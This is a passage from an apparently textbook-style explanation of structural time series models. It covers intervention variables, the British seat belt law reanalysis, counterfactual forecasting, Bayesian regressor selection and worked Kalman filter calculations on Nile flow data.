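The AIC is also unreliable for deciding whether to include a regressor. The coefficient adds a starting value, which makes the comparison depend on units, as it does for a slope. Adding the petrol price improved the AIC from −1.877 to −1.886. Multiplying the logged price by 100 would leave the forecasts unchanged but raise the AIC to −1.838, so the petrol price would appear to make the model worse. The ratio of a coefficient to its standard error is a safer guide because it does not depend on units.

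### Future values of the regressors

A forecast for next month needs next month's x_t. Some regressors have known future values, such as the number of working days, the date of Easter, or a law that will stay in force. The future petrol price is unknown, so the forecaster has to predict it, assume a value, or use a model that doesn't need it.

Antoniou and colleagues left out the last six months of the drivers series, July to December 1984, and forecast them using the actual petrol prices for those months. All six observations fell inside the 90 per cent limits. This checks the relation between prices and casualties, but a forecaster in June 1984 would not have had the prices. The check is also lenient, because intervals that really contained only 80 per cent of observations would pass it about one time in four if the six months were independent.

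The extra uncertainty is easy to calculate. If x̂ is the forecast of the regressor, with variance V_x, and β̂ is the estimated coefficient, with variance V_β, and the two errors are independent, the regression term has variance

β̂²V_x + x̂²V_β + V_xV_β.

Software that treats the future regressor as known includes only the middle term. For the drivers, a petrol price forecast with a standard deviation of 10 per cent adds 0.0008 to a one-month forecast variance of about 0.0052, which widens the interval by 7 per cent. With a coefficient of −1, the same uncertainty would add 0.01 and almost triple the variance.

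A forecaster can sometimes avoid having to predict the regressor by using an older value of it. If petrol prices affect driving after three months, the prices needed for the next three monthly forecasts are already known. A forecaster can also build a structural model for the regressor, simulate many future paths from it, and run the main forecast along each one. When the regressor is as hard to predict as the series, it may be better to leave it out, because the level already includes its past effect and errors in predicting it can't then affect the forecast.

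### Pulses, level shifts and slope shifts

Regressors that mark events are called intervention variables and written w_t, with a coefficient λ. Commandeur and colleagues give codings for the three common kinds, shown here for an event in February 1983.

| Variable | January | February | March | April | Effect on the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | one observation is out of line |
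| Level shift | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the series moves up or down and stays there |
| Slope shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | the series starts to rise or fall at a new rate |

A pulse for a single month has the same effect on the forecasts as deleting that month's observation. Its coefficient takes whatever value makes the model fit that month exactly, so the observation doesn't affect the estimated level. Pulses are suitable for a strike or a recording error.

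A level shift variable acts as a single level disturbance of unlimited size. Without it, the filter would treat a sudden fall as partly noise and lower the level over several months, and the estimated level variance would rise to accommodate the jump. Forecast intervals would then be too wide for the whole series. With the variable included, the first observation after the event only helps estimate λ and can't test the model, since any value would fit.

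The slope shift suits a measure whose effect builds up gradually, such as a rule that applies only to new cars. In a logged series, a coefficient of −0.01 a month leaves the series 11 per cent lower in the twelfth month, and the reduction keeps growing for as long as the variable stays in the model. A slope shift can therefore produce absurd long-range forecasts unless the forecaster stops it at some date.

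Intervention coefficients are almost always fixed. Antoniou and colleagues remark that a drifting coefficient is technically possible but that nobody uses one in practice. This is because w_t is always 1 after the event, so a drifting λ_t is a second random-walk level on top of the first, and only their sum can be estimated from the data. Land area is ruled out as a regressor for the same reason.

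### The British seat belt law

The best-known intervention study in this literature concerns the British seat belt law, which applied to drivers and front-seat passengers. The law began as a three-year trial that Parliament had to vote to keep. In the January 1986 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Seat belts*, the transport minister David Mitchell said that belt wearing had never exceeded 40 per cent before the law and had risen at once to about 95 per cent. Such a large and sudden change in behaviour is close to ideal for a level-shift variable.

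The government had asked Durbin and Harvey, both professors at the London School of Economics, for an independent assessment. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1985), the assessment was to cover all road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. The journal version, *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986), used structural models of monthly casualties and compared them with ARIMA-based intervention analysis. The data in R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* include separate casualty series for different road users, the distance driven, the petrol price and a variable equal to 1 in the months when the law was in force.

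Blakemore, in *Trial goes full circle*, an article in a trade magazine, quotes the estimates from the professors' report to the government.

| Road user | Covered by the law | Change in numbers killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | yes | −23% |
| Light goods vehicle drivers | yes | −20% |
| Light goods vehicle passengers | yes | −22% |
| Rear-seat car passengers | no | +3% |
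| Cyclists | no | +5% |
| Pedestrians | no | −0.5% |

Durbin and Harvey also reported a substantial fall for front-seat car passengers. None of the changes for people the law did not cover was statistically significant. This contrast is stronger evidence of the law's effect than any single result, because better weather or lighter traffic would have helped pedestrians and rear-seat passengers too.

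In Antoniou and colleagues' reanalysis of the drivers series, the law's coefficient was −0.240 with a standard error of 0.053 when the level could move. Since the series is in logarithms, a coefficient λ corresponds to a proportional change of e^λ − 1, so the estimated fall was 21.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 29 per cent. Adding the petrol price changed the estimate only to 21.1 per cent. With a fixed level, the estimated fall was 23 per cent and the coefficient was 11.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.5 with a moving level.

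More years of data would hardly have improved the estimate. Because the level moves, casualties in 1970 provide almost no information about the level just before the law, and the estimate depends mainly on the months close to the change. If the seasonal pattern is ignored, the estimated variances imply a standard error of 0.052 for a series of unlimited length, barely below the 0.053 from sixteen years. With a fixed level, the standard error is 0.022 because a month from 1970 is then as informative as one from 1982.

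Critics objected that the law wasn't the only change that year. Ivan Lawrence, a Conservative member of Parliament who opposed it, pointed in the debate to a drink-driving campaign and a new breath-testing machine. He said the Department of Transport had itself claimed a 23 per cent fall in deaths between 10 pm and 4 am, the main drink-driving hours, while driver deaths at other times fell by only 3 per cent. A level-shift variable alone can't separate the law's effect from the effects of these other changes, because it picks up every lasting change that began around its date.

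The objection has some force, because the Transport Act brought in the belt law, the drink-driving measures and new rules for learner motorcyclists. Broughton (1990), in *Trends in drink/driving revealed by recent road accident data*, estimated that 490 fewer people died and 36,000 fewer were injured in the year after the Act took effect. He separated drink-driving from the rest by comparing night casualties with day casualties. Failed breath tests were about ten times as common among drivers who had accidents at night as among those who had them at other times (13.7 against 1.4 per cent in 1987), so a fall in the ratio of night to day casualties points to less drink-driving.

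Timing can also help separate the effect of belts from that of drink-driving, since Broughton dates the rapid change in drink-driving to May 1983, three months after the belt law. Adding a second level shift from May would leave February, March and April to identify the effect of belts. With the variances that Antoniou and colleagues estimated, and again without the seasonal pattern, the standard error would rise only from 0.052 to 0.056, because the level moves and distant months therefore add little information. The effect of a publicity campaign that began before May would still be mixed with that of belts.

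The other main objection was that belted drivers feel safer, take more risks and so injure other people. John Adams, a geographer at University College London, had argued this for years. Drawing on his work, Lawrence told Parliament that deaths had risen by 27 per cent among rear-seat passengers, at least 14 per cent among pedestrians and more than 40 per cent among cyclists. These figures are much worse than the estimates in the table, which combine deaths with serious injuries. Durbin and Harvey had conceded that they could not fully explain the difference, and they put more weight on the combined figures. Lawrence replied that an injury as slight as a broken finger could count as "serious".

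Deaths are the more reliable category but a much noisier one. Broughton lists the monthly deaths of car occupants on built-up roads in 1986, which ranged from 34 to 60 around an average of 47. Chance alone would give counts of that size a standard deviation of 6.8. The actual figure was 7.6, so chance could explain nearly all the variation. Percentage changes in small monthly counts are hard to trust without a standard error, and Lawrence gave none. Mitchell replied that the law had prevented at least 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries a year, after allowing for increases among other road users. Parliament kept the law. The structural models support a large fall in casualties among drivers, but they don't rule out a small shift of risk onto cyclists.

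Broughton also doubted that the more complex statistical method was worth the trouble, since a simple regression with a straight-line trend had given very similar results for the belt law. The reanalysis by Antoniou and colleagues also found effects of similar size, 23 per cent with a fixed level and 21 per cent with a moving one. But the standard errors differ by a factor of more than two, which would matter a great deal for a law with a smaller effect. Broughton himself had replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, because a constant trend became less plausible the longer the period he studied.

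### Forecasting the series without the change

A level-shift variable assumes that the effect arrives at once and stays the same. Brodersen and colleagues avoid this assumption by forecasting what would have happened without the event:

1. Fit the model to the data from before the event.
2. Forecast the later months, using the actual values of the regressors in those months.
3. Subtract the forecasts from the observations, which gives an estimated effect for each month.

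For given variances, the result is the same as adding a separate pulse for every month after the event. The effect can build up, fade or change sign, but each monthly estimate is less precise than the estimate of a single level shift. In the drivers series, the standard error of the monthly effect would grow from about 0.073 in February 1983 to 0.126 in December 1984, because the forecast becomes less certain with time. The average effect over those 23 months would have a standard error of 0.072, compared with 0.052 for the level shift. If there is good reason to expect a lasting step, assuming one gives a more precise estimate.

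The regressors, or controls, are usually similar series that the event did not affect. To measure the effect of an advertising campaign in one country, Brodersen and colleagues would use sales in other countries, since these reflect the state of the industry without the campaign. The method fails if the event affects the controls too. If an American campaign also raises sales in Canada, the forecast for the United States is too high and the campaign looks less effective than it was. Pedestrian casualties could cause a similar problem as a control for the seat belt law. If Adams was right that the law raised them, the forecast for drivers would be too high and the law would appear to have helped drivers more than it did.

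Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on simulated daily data with two regressors and drifting coefficients, running 256 simulations for each size of effect. Over a six-month campaign, the method missed an effect of 1 per cent in about 90 per cent of cases and detected an effect of 25 per cent in most. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect about 95 per cent of the time. This was a favourable test because the fitted model had the same form as the process that produced the data. Tripling the standard deviation of the coefficients' random walk 90 days into the campaign made the estimates much less accurate. Data from after the event cannot be used to distinguish a change in the relation between the series and its controls from an effect of the event.

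### Selecting among many regressors

Analysts often have more candidate regressors than they can use. *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series* (Scott and Varian, 2013) forecasts unemployment benefit claims and retail sales from search engine queries, where thousands of search terms might matter. In *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series* (Scott and Varian, 2013), a study of consumer sentiment and gun sales, the candidates outnumber the observations, so ordinary regression has no unique solution.

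One way to choose among many candidate regressors is to use a spike-and-slab prior, a statement of what the analyst believes about each coefficient before seeing the data. It combines a probability that the coefficient is exactly zero (the spike) with a wide normal distribution for its value if it is not (the slab). The analyst mainly has to state how many regressors are likely to matter. With 100 candidates and three expected to matter, each has a prior probability of 0.03 of being in the model.

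A computer then simulates many versions of the model. In each round, it draws paths for the level and the other time-varying components, subtracts them from the data, and includes or excludes each regressor in turn. The share of rounds that include a regressor estimates the probability that it belongs in the model. The forecast averages over all the rounds, so it doesn't depend on one set of regressors, and its interval includes the uncertainty about which regressors belong.

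The prior can matter as much as the data. Suppose the slab carries as much information as one observation, which is Brodersen and colleagues' default. If the analyst starts at even odds, the petrol price, at 2.8 standard errors from zero in 192 months, has about a 79 per cent probability of belonging in the model. If it is one of 100 candidates with three expected to matter, the probability is about 10 per cent. The seat belt law, at 5.1 standard errors, has a probability above 99 per cent in both cases. The lower probability for the petrol price is reasonable because, among 100 useless regressors, one or two would be expected to reach 2.5 standard errors by chance. An analyst with a good reason to include a variable can set its prior probability to one.

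Inclusion probabilities are hard to interpret when regressors are similar. If two search terms rise and fall together, the simulation may use one in half the rounds and the other in the rest. Each then has a probability near 50 per cent, although the model almost always includes one of them. This doesn't affect the forecast, but a list of "important" regressors would be misleading.

The method is fast because the coefficients are fixed, so the odds for each regressor can be calculated directly. Drifting coefficients make the search much harder. Brodersen and colleagues mention that the work can be reduced either by summarising many regressors with a few common factors or by using a version of the prior that can set a coefficient to zero in some periods but not in others. For most series it is simpler to select regressors with fixed coefficients first, then test whether the coefficients of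 the few that remain drift. The first step could exclude a regressor whose effect changed sign halfway through the series, because its average effect may be close to zero.

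## Running the Kalman filter on the simplest model

Once a forecaster has chosen the trend and regression components, the Kalman filter estimates them. In the local level model, the state contains only the level, so the filter reduces to a few lines of arithmetic simple enough to do on paper. This arithmetic treats the variances σ²_ε and σ²_ξ as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from the data.

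### One fact about normal variables

The filter follows from a single fact about two variables, x and y, that are jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them is normal. Let m_x and m_y be their means, σ²_x and σ²_y their variances, and σ_xy their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means. For someone who has observed y, x is still normal, with

mean m_x + (σ_xy/σ²_y)(y − m_y) and variance σ²_x − (σ_xy)²/σ²_y.

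Koopman (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, proves this by building both variables from two independent standard normal variables, z_1 and z_2. If ρ is the correlation between x and y, he can write

y = m_y + σ_y z_1,

x = m_x + σ_x(ρz_1 + √(1 − ρ²) z_2).

Observing y determines z_1 exactly, since z_1 = (y − m_y)/σ_y, but gives no information about z_2. The mean of x is then m_x + σ_xρz_1, and the remaining variance is σ²_x(1 − ρ²). Replacing ρ by σ_xy/(σ_xσ_y) gives the two formulas. The estimate of x changes in proportion to y − m_y, the difference between y and its expected value, while the remaining variance does not depend on the value of y.

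For the Nile, let x be this year's level and y this year's flow. Given all earlier flows, the level has mean a_t and variance P_t. The flow is the level plus the irregular, so its mean is also a_t and its variance is P_t + σ²_ε. Because the irregular is independent of the level, the covariance between the level and the flow is the variance of the level, P_t. Putting these values into the two formulas gives the filter.

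### Predict, compare, correct, move on

Each period has four steps:

1. Predict: the forecast of y_t is a_t, and the forecast variance is F_t = P_t + σ²_ε.
2. Compare: the forecast error is v_t = y_t − a_t.
3. Correct: the Kalman gain is K_t = P_t/F_t. The filtered level is a_t + K_t v_t, and its variance is P_t(1 − K_t).
4. Move on: the predicted level for the next period is a_{t+1} = a_t + K_t v_t, with variance P_{t+1} = P_t(1 − K_t) + σ²_ξ.

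The forecast variance comes from uncertainty about the level and noise in the observation. The gain is the share that comes from uncertainty about the level. If the level is very uncertain and the noise is small, the gain is close to 1 and the filtered level is almost equal to the new observation. If the forecaster already knows the level well, the gain is close to 0 and the filter treats most of the forecast error as noise.

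The correction always reduces the variance of the level. It combines the prediction and the observation like two independent measurements, so the reciprocal of the filtered variance is 1/P_t + 1/σ²_ε. The filtered variance also equals K_tσ²_ε, a convenient form for hand calculation. Predicting the next period's level leaves the estimate unchanged, because the level disturbance has mean zero, but adds the disturbance's variance, σ²_ξ, to the variance of the level.

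The new level is again normally distributed, so the same four steps apply in the next period. The forecaster can discard the old observations because a_{t+1} and P_{t+1} contain all their information about future values.

The observations affect a_t and v_t but not P_t, F_t or K_t. An analyst who knows the two variances could therefore calculate the gains for the next ten years today. For the same reason, a run of unusually large errors does not widen the forecast intervals, and the filter does not correct the variances if they are wrong.

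### The Nile by hand

*SsfPack 2.0* (Koopman, Shephard and Doornik, 1998), the manual for a state space program, lists all 100 flows, measured at Aswan. The first four are 1,120, 1,160, 963 and 1,210. The irregular variance is 15,099 (standard deviation 123), and the level variance is 1,469.1 (standard deviation 38).

Nothing is known about the level before 1871, so the filter starts with an infinite variance, which is called a diffuse start. This makes the first gain 1, so the filtered level for 1871 equals that year's flow, 1,120, and its variance equals the irregular variance, 15,099. The predicted level for 1872 is the same, but its variance is larger by the level variance, so a_2 = 1,120 and P_2 = 16,568.

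The forecast for 1872 is 1,120, with variance 16,568 + 15,099 = 31,667. The actual flow is 1,160, an error of 40. The gain is 16,568/31,667 = 0.523, so the estimated level rises by 20.9 to 1,140.9. The level's variance falls to 0.523 × 15,099, or about 7,900, then rises to 9,369 when the filter predicts the level for 1873.

In 1873 the flow drops to 963, giving a forecast error of −177.9. The forecast variance is 24,468 and the gain is 0.383, so the level falls by 68.1 to 1,072.8, which becomes the forecast for 1874.

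| Year | Flow | Predicted level a_t | P_t | v_t | F_t | K_t | Filtered level | Filtered variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1,120 | none | unlimited | none | unlimited | 1 | 1,120.0 | 15,099 |
| 1872 | 1,160 | 1,120.0 | 16,568 | 40.0 | 31,667 | 0.523 | 1,140.9 | 7,900 |
| 1873 | 963 | 1,140.9 | 9,369 | −177.9 | 24,468 | 0.383 | 1,072.8 | 5,781 |
| 1874 | 1,210 | 1,072.8 | 7,251 | 137.2 | 22,350 | 0.324 | 1,117.3 | 4,898 |

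These figures agree with the computer output in Zivot (2011), *State Space Modeling Using SsfPack in S+FinMetrics 3.0*, which lists errors of 40.00 and −177.93, gains of 0.5232 and 0.3829, and filtered levels of 1,120.0, 1,140.9 and 1,072.8. The two variances are also Zivot's estimates. Mattias Villani's tutorial *State Space Models* obtains variances of 15,101 and 1,467 using different software and a different starting assumption. Using these values instead would change each gain in the table by less than 0.001.

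The early gains are close to those of a simple average. If the level never moved, the first four gains would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the filtered level would be the mean of the flows so far. Multiplying out the corrections for the Nile's 1873 level gives weights of 0.38 on the 1873 flow, 0.32 on 1872 and 0.29 on 1871. With so little data, averaging out noise improves the forecast more than favouring the newest flow does.

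### Why the gain settles

The gain in a simple average keeps falling towards zero, but in the local level model it stops falling because each move to the next period adds σ²_ξ to the variance P_t. The correction removes more variance when P_t is larger, so P_t settles at the value where the correction removes exactly as much as the move adds.

To find that value, set P_{t+1} and P_t both equal to P:

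P = Pσ²_ε/(P + σ²_ε) + σ²_ξ.

Multiplying both sides by P + σ²_ε and cancelling Pσ²_ε leaves a quadratic equation,

P² − σ²_ξP − σ²_ξσ²_ε = 0,

whose positive solution is

P = ½(σ²_ξ + √(σ⁴_ξ + 4σ²_ξσ²_ε)).

For the Nile, P is 5,501. The forecast variance is 20,600 and the gain is 5,501/20,600 = 0.267, which matches the gain for 1970 in the last row of Zivot's output.

The filter reaches this value from any starting point. After each period, the gap between P_t and the settled P is the old gap multiplied by (1 − K_t)(1 − K), where K is the settled gain. Both factors are below 1, so the gap shrinks. For the Nile, the gap is 11,067 in 1872 and 3,868 in 1873. Once the gain is near 0.267, the gap roughly halves each year. By 1880, the tenth year, the gain is 0.268, and it hardly changes over the remaining ninety years.

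The variance of the filtered level also settles, at 4,032, which is a standard deviation of 63. If the level were fixed, averaging 3.7 flows would give the same precision. Extra years of data help the forecaster estimate the two variances more accurately, but they add almost nothing to the estimate of the current level, because old flows reflect a level that has since moved.

### The settled filter is exponential smoothing

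With a constant gain K, the correction and the move combine into one line:

a_{t+1} = a_t + K(y_t − a_t) = Ky_t + (1 − K)a_t.

This is the updating rule of exponential smoothing, in which the new forecast is a weighted average of the newest observation and the old forecast. Replacing a_t by Ky_{t−1} + (1 − K)a_{t−1}, and repeating this back to the start, gives

a_{t+1} = Ky_t + K(1 − K)y_{t−1} + K(1 − K)²y_{t−2} + … + (1 − K)^t a_1.

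The last term shrinks toward zero as t grows, and the weights on the observations then sum to 1. For the Nile, the five newest flows have weights of 0.267, 0.196, 0.143, 0.105 and 0.077, and the ten newest together have about 96 per cent of the weight. The gain is still falling in the first few years, so the equivalence holds only after the gain has settled.

QuantEcon derives Muth's result in the same way, from the steady-state filter. Unlike the old smoothing rule, the model gives a variance for the forecast and a reason for choosing a particular weight. A forecaster who smooths with a weight of 0.2 out of habit is implicitly assuming that q, the signal-to-noise ratio, is 0.05.

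The gain is a share of the forecast variance, so it cannot exceed 1. The local level model therefore never produces smoothing weights between 1 and 2. An unrestricted ARIMA(0,1,1) model does allow these weights, which make the forecast overshoot the newest observation.

### How the signal-to-noise ratio sets the gain

Dividing the quadratic equation for P by σ²_ε twice leaves an equation in P/σ²_ε and q alone. The settled gain therefore depends only on q:

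K = ½(√(q² + 4q) − q), or equivalently q = K²/(1 − K).

This is the weight 1 + θ from the ARIMA form. Multiplying both variances by four leaves every gain and every estimated level unchanged, but doubles all the standard deviations. The ratio of the variances determines the forecasts, and their sizes determine the width of the intervals.

| Series | q | Settled gain | Newest observations needed for 90% of the weight |
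|---|---|---|---|
| QuantEcon's simulated example | 0.04 | 0.18 | 12 |
| Nile | 0.097 | 0.27 | 8 |
| Norwegian road deaths (logs) | 1.44 | 0.68 | 3 |
| British drivers (logs), no seasonal component | 5.3 | 0.86 | 2 |

An observation 100 units above its forecast raises the estimated level by 18 units when q is 0.04 and by 86 when q is 5.3. The forecast is therefore mostly an average of past data at the lower q and close to the last observation at the higher one.

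The gain is not very sensitive to q. Doubling q for the Nile raises the gain only from 0.267 to 0.354. If 0.267 is correct, using 0.354 gives a forecast error variance of about 20,870, 1.3 per cent above the minimum. Halving q raises the variance by about the same amount. A rough estimate of q is therefore good enough for forecasting the next flow.

### Missing observations

When an observation is missing, there is nothing to compare with the forecast, so the forecaster skips the correction. Commandeur and colleagues do this by setting v_t and K_t to zero. The move to the next period still happens:

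a_{t+1} = a_t and P_{t+1} = P_t + σ²_ξ.

If the 1873 flow were missing, the predicted level for 1874 would stay at 1,140.9, and its variance would grow from 9,369 to 10,838. The gain in 1874 would then be 0.418, compared with 0.324 when the 1873 flow is available. The 1874 flow of 1,210 would raise the level to 1,169.8, compared with 1,117.3 in the table, because the low 1873 flow would no longer lower the estimate and the 1874 flow would get more weight.

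Once the gain has settled at 0.267, one missing year raises the next gain to 0.316, and ten missing years raise it to 0.572. Ordinary exponential smoothing keeps the same weight after a gap, so it reacts too slowly when the data resume.

Filling the gap with the forecast would make the filter reduce the variance as if the invented flow were real, even though the error is zero and the level doesn't change. In the 1873 example, the next gain would be 0.324 instead of 0.418, and the forecast interval would be too narrow. Missing-value codes can cause larger errors. The program that Koopman and colleagues document uses −9999.99. If an analyst passed a file with that code to software that did not recognise it, one entry would lower the Nile's estimated level by nearly 3,000 at the settled gain.

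Future observations are missing too, so the same rule produces forecasts several periods ahead. Zivot adds empty years after 1970 and gets a forecast of 798.37 for each. The standard errors are 74.17, 83.49 and 91.87 for the first three years and 219.33 for the thirtieth. These are the square roots of P_t, so they describe uncertainty about the level. Uncertainty about the flow also includes the irregular, so the standard deviation of the flow forecast for 1971 is 143.5.

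### In what sense the filter is best

Textbooks often call the Kalman filter optimal, which requires that the model is right and its variances are known. If the disturbances are also normal, no other estimate of the level from the observations up to time t, linear or non-linear, has a smaller mean squared error than the filtered level. This is because the filtered level is the mean of μ_t given those observations, and the expected squared error of any other estimate is the filtered variance plus the squared distance between that estimate and the filtered level.

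Koopman states in his doctoral thesis, *Diagnostic checking and intra daily effects in time series models*, that if the disturbances are not normal, the filter is only the best linear estimator. It has the smallest mean squared error among weighted sums of the observations, but a non-linear formula may do better. The mean squared error of a weighted sum depends only on means, variances and covariances. These are the same whether or not the disturbances are normal, so the best weights are the same too.

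Both versions of the guarantee assume that the variances are known. When an analyst estimates q from the same data, the weights depend on the observations, so neither version holds exactly. Judging by the Nile figures, the loss of accuracy in the next forecast is usually small.

The restriction to linear estimators matters more when a series has outliers. In 1899 the Nile's flow was 774, against a forecast of 1,133, and the filter lowered the level by 96. In 1913 the flow was only 456, against a forecast of 856, and the filter lowered the level by 107. Both times it attributed 26.7 per cent of the error to the level, although the drop in flow lasted after 1899 and did not after 1913. The flow averaged 1,098 in the fourteen years before 1899 and 847 in the fourteen years from 1899, whereas the averages for the fourteen years before and after 1913 were 847 and 842.

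Harvey and Luati (2012), in *Filtering with heavy tails*, propose a filter for noise that produces more extreme values than a normal distribution does. They replace the forecast error v in the correction with

v/(1 + v²/ν),

where v is measured in units of the noise's scale and ν, the degrees of freedom (here not the slope), is smaller when extreme values are more common. With ν = 3, an error of 1 counts as 0.75 and an error of 5 as only 0.54, whereas in the Kalman filter an error of 5 counts five times as much as an error of 1. For monthly working hours in American manufacturing, they found that outliers moved the ordinary filter's level more than was desirable. On the Nile, their rule would have reduced the unnecessary correction in 1913, but it would also have made the filter slower to respond in 1899.

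## Dividing a forecast and its error among the components

In the local level model, a forecast error has only two sources, the level and the irregular. A model with a slope and a regressor has more hidden quantities, but each new observation is still a single number, so the filter has to update all of them from one error. It uses the same four steps, with the level replaced by a list of quantities and its variance by a table of variances and covariances.

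### The filter in matrix form

For a local linear trend with one regressor, the state is the column

α_t = (μ_t, ν_t, β_t)′,

where the prime turns a row into a column. The observation equation is y_t = Z_tα_t + ε_t, with

Z_t = (1, 0, x_t).

Multiplying Z_t by the state gives μ_t + β_t x_t, the level plus the regression effect. Koopman, Shephard and Doornik (1999), in *Statistical algorithms for models in state space using SsfPack 2.2*, call this sum the signal. The slope's entry in Z_t is zero because the slope affects only later observations.

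The state equation is α_{t+1} = Tα_t plus the disturbances. Each row of T shows how to build one element of the next state from the current one:

| | μ_t | ν_t | β_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_{t+1} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ν_{t+1} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| β_{t+1} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The disturbance variances σ²_ξ, σ²_ζ and σ²_η stand on the diagonal of a matrix Q, with zeros elsewhere. The predicted state a_t now has three elements, and P_t is a three-by-three matrix with the variances of their errors on the diagonal and the covariances between those errors off it. The steps are:

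1. Predict: the forecast is Z_t a_t, with variance F_t = Z_t P_t Z_t′ + σ²_ε.
2. Compare: the forecast error is v_t = y_t − Z_t a_t.
3. Correct: the gain is K_t = P_t Z_t′/F_t. The filtered state is a_t + K_t v_t, with variance P_t − K_t F_t K_t′.
4. Move on: multiply the filtered state by T to get a_{t+1}. Multiply its variance by T on the left and T′ on the right, then add Q, to get P_{t+1}.

The gain has one entry for each element of the state and is derived in the same way as for a single level. A second regressor would add an entry to the state and to Z_t, and a row and column to T, Q and P_t, but F_t would still be a single number. Laine (2019) points out in *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis* that F_t is the only thing the filter has to invert, so a long state takes little computing time.

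### A worked example

Suppose last period's filtered level was 98 and its filtered slope was 2, so the predicted level is 100. The coefficient is 5 and the regressor is x_t = 3, so the regression effect is 15 and the forecast is 115. The variances in P_t are 4 for the level, 1 for the slope and 0.25 for the coefficient. The covariance between the level and slope is 1, and the other covariances are zero. The variance σ²_ε is 3.75.

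Multiplying P_t by Z_t′ gives the covariance of each element with the new observation:

- level: 4 + 3 × 0 = 4
- slope: 1 + 3 × 0 = 1
- coefficient: 0 + 3 × 0.25 = 0.75

The variance of the signal is 4 + 3 × 0.75 = 6.25, and adding the variance of the irregular gives F_t = 10. Dividing the three covariances by 10 gives gains of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.075.

The observation turns out to be 120, so the forecast error is 5.

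| Component | Part of the forecast | Change in the estimate | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | +2 | 2 |
| Slope | already in the level | +0.5 | none |
| Coefficient | 5 × 3 = 15 | +0.375 | 3 × 0.375 = 1.125 |
| Irregular | 0 | | 1.875 |
| Total | 115 | | 5 |

The irregular accounts for σ²_ε/F_t of the error, or 37.5 per cent. The parts always add up to the error because the filtered components must add up to the observation, here 102 + 16.125 + 1.875 = 120. The change in the slope is not one of these parts, since this period's observation does not include the slope.

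For the next period, the level is 102 + 2.5 = 104.5. If x_{t+1} is 4, the regression effect is 5.375 × 4 = 21.5 and the forecast is 126. If the observation of 120 had been missing, the forecast would have been 122, so the error of 5 raised the next forecast by 4.

Programs define the gain differently, so their figures may not match these. Commandeur and colleagues include the move to the next period, so their gain for the level would be 0.5 here, the sum of the level's 0.4 and the slope's 0.1. The R package *KFAS* (Helske, 2016) stores P_t Z_t′ without dividing by F_t, which would give 4. The forecasts are the same in all three conventions.

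### When the errors in the estimates are correlated

The correction changes the covariance between the errors in the estimated level and coefficient from zero to −0.3, a correlation of −0.44. The observation contains information about the sum of the level and the regression effect but not about each separately, so if the estimated level is too high, the estimated coefficient is probably too low.

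Suppose the covariance between the level and the coefficient had been −0.5 before the observation arrived, with everything else unchanged. The covariance of the level with the observation falls from 4 to 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and that of the coefficient with the observation falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The variance of the signal is 2.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.25, so F_t is 7. The table shows how the same error of 5 divides in this case and in one with a stronger covariance.

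| Level–coefficient covariance | F_t | Level | Regression | Irregular | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.88 | 126.0 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 1.79 | 0.54 | 2.68 | 125.2 |
| −0.8 | 5.2 | 1.54 | −0.14 | 3.61 | 124.3 |

When the covariance is negative, the errors in the two estimates partly cancel, so the variance of the signal falls from 6.25 to 3.25 and then to 1.45. An error of 5 is then more surprising, and more of it is probably noise. The irregular's share rises from 38 per cent to 54 and then to 72.

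In the last row, the coefficient falls although the observation was above its forecast. The surprise suggests that the estimated level was too low, and when that happens the estimated coefficient is usually too high. This indirect evidence for a smaller coefficient outweighs the direct evidence for a larger one. An analyst who sees a coefficient move in an unexpected direction should check the covariances in P_t before suspecting a programming error.

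### How the slope changes

The slope has a zero in Z_t, so the filter can revise it only through its covariance with a component that affects the observation, which in the example is the level. A level above its prediction is partly a sign that the level has been rising faster than the forecaster thought. If the covariance between level and slope were zero, the slope would stay at 2 and the next forecast would be 125.5 instead of 126.

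The covariance between the level and the slope arises in the move to the next period, because the new level contains the old slope and therefore any error in it. The move adds the variance of the slope to the previous covariance. In the example, the correction leaves a covariance of 0.6 and a slope variance of 0.9, so the next period starts with a covariance of 1.5. By then the slope and the regression coefficient also have a small covariance, −0.075, so the regression term slightly influences the slope.

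Because the evidence is indirect, slopes usually have large standard errors. Helske fits a random-walk level with a fixed slope to yearly alcohol-related deaths among Finns aged 40 to 49, from 1969 to 2007. The final slope is 0.84 deaths per 100,000 people a year with a standard error of 0.34, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the level's random movement. The estimated level variance is 4.3, and the average of 38 yearly disturbances with that variance has a standard deviation of 0.34. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many years of data.

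### Reporting a decomposition

A forecast of 126 is easier to use if the reader can see its components and how certain each one is. The standard errors come from P_{t+1}, which also depends on the disturbance variances. The table uses σ²_ξ = 1, σ²_ζ = 0.1 and a fixed coefficient.

| Component | Contribution | Standard error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 104.5 | 2.35 | 5.50 |
| Regression effect | 21.5 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
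| Twice the covariance of these two | | | −3.00 |
| Irregular | 0 | 1.94 | 3.75 |
| Forecast | 126.0 | 3.06 | 9.35 |

The contributions sum to the forecast, but the component variances give the variance of its error only when the covariances are included. Without the covariance row, the variances total 12.35, and an interval built from that total would be 15 per cent too wide. A report should therefore include the covariance row, or at least state the standard error of the total separately. It would also be a mistake to drop a component because its standard error is large, since much of that uncertainty may cancel against another component.

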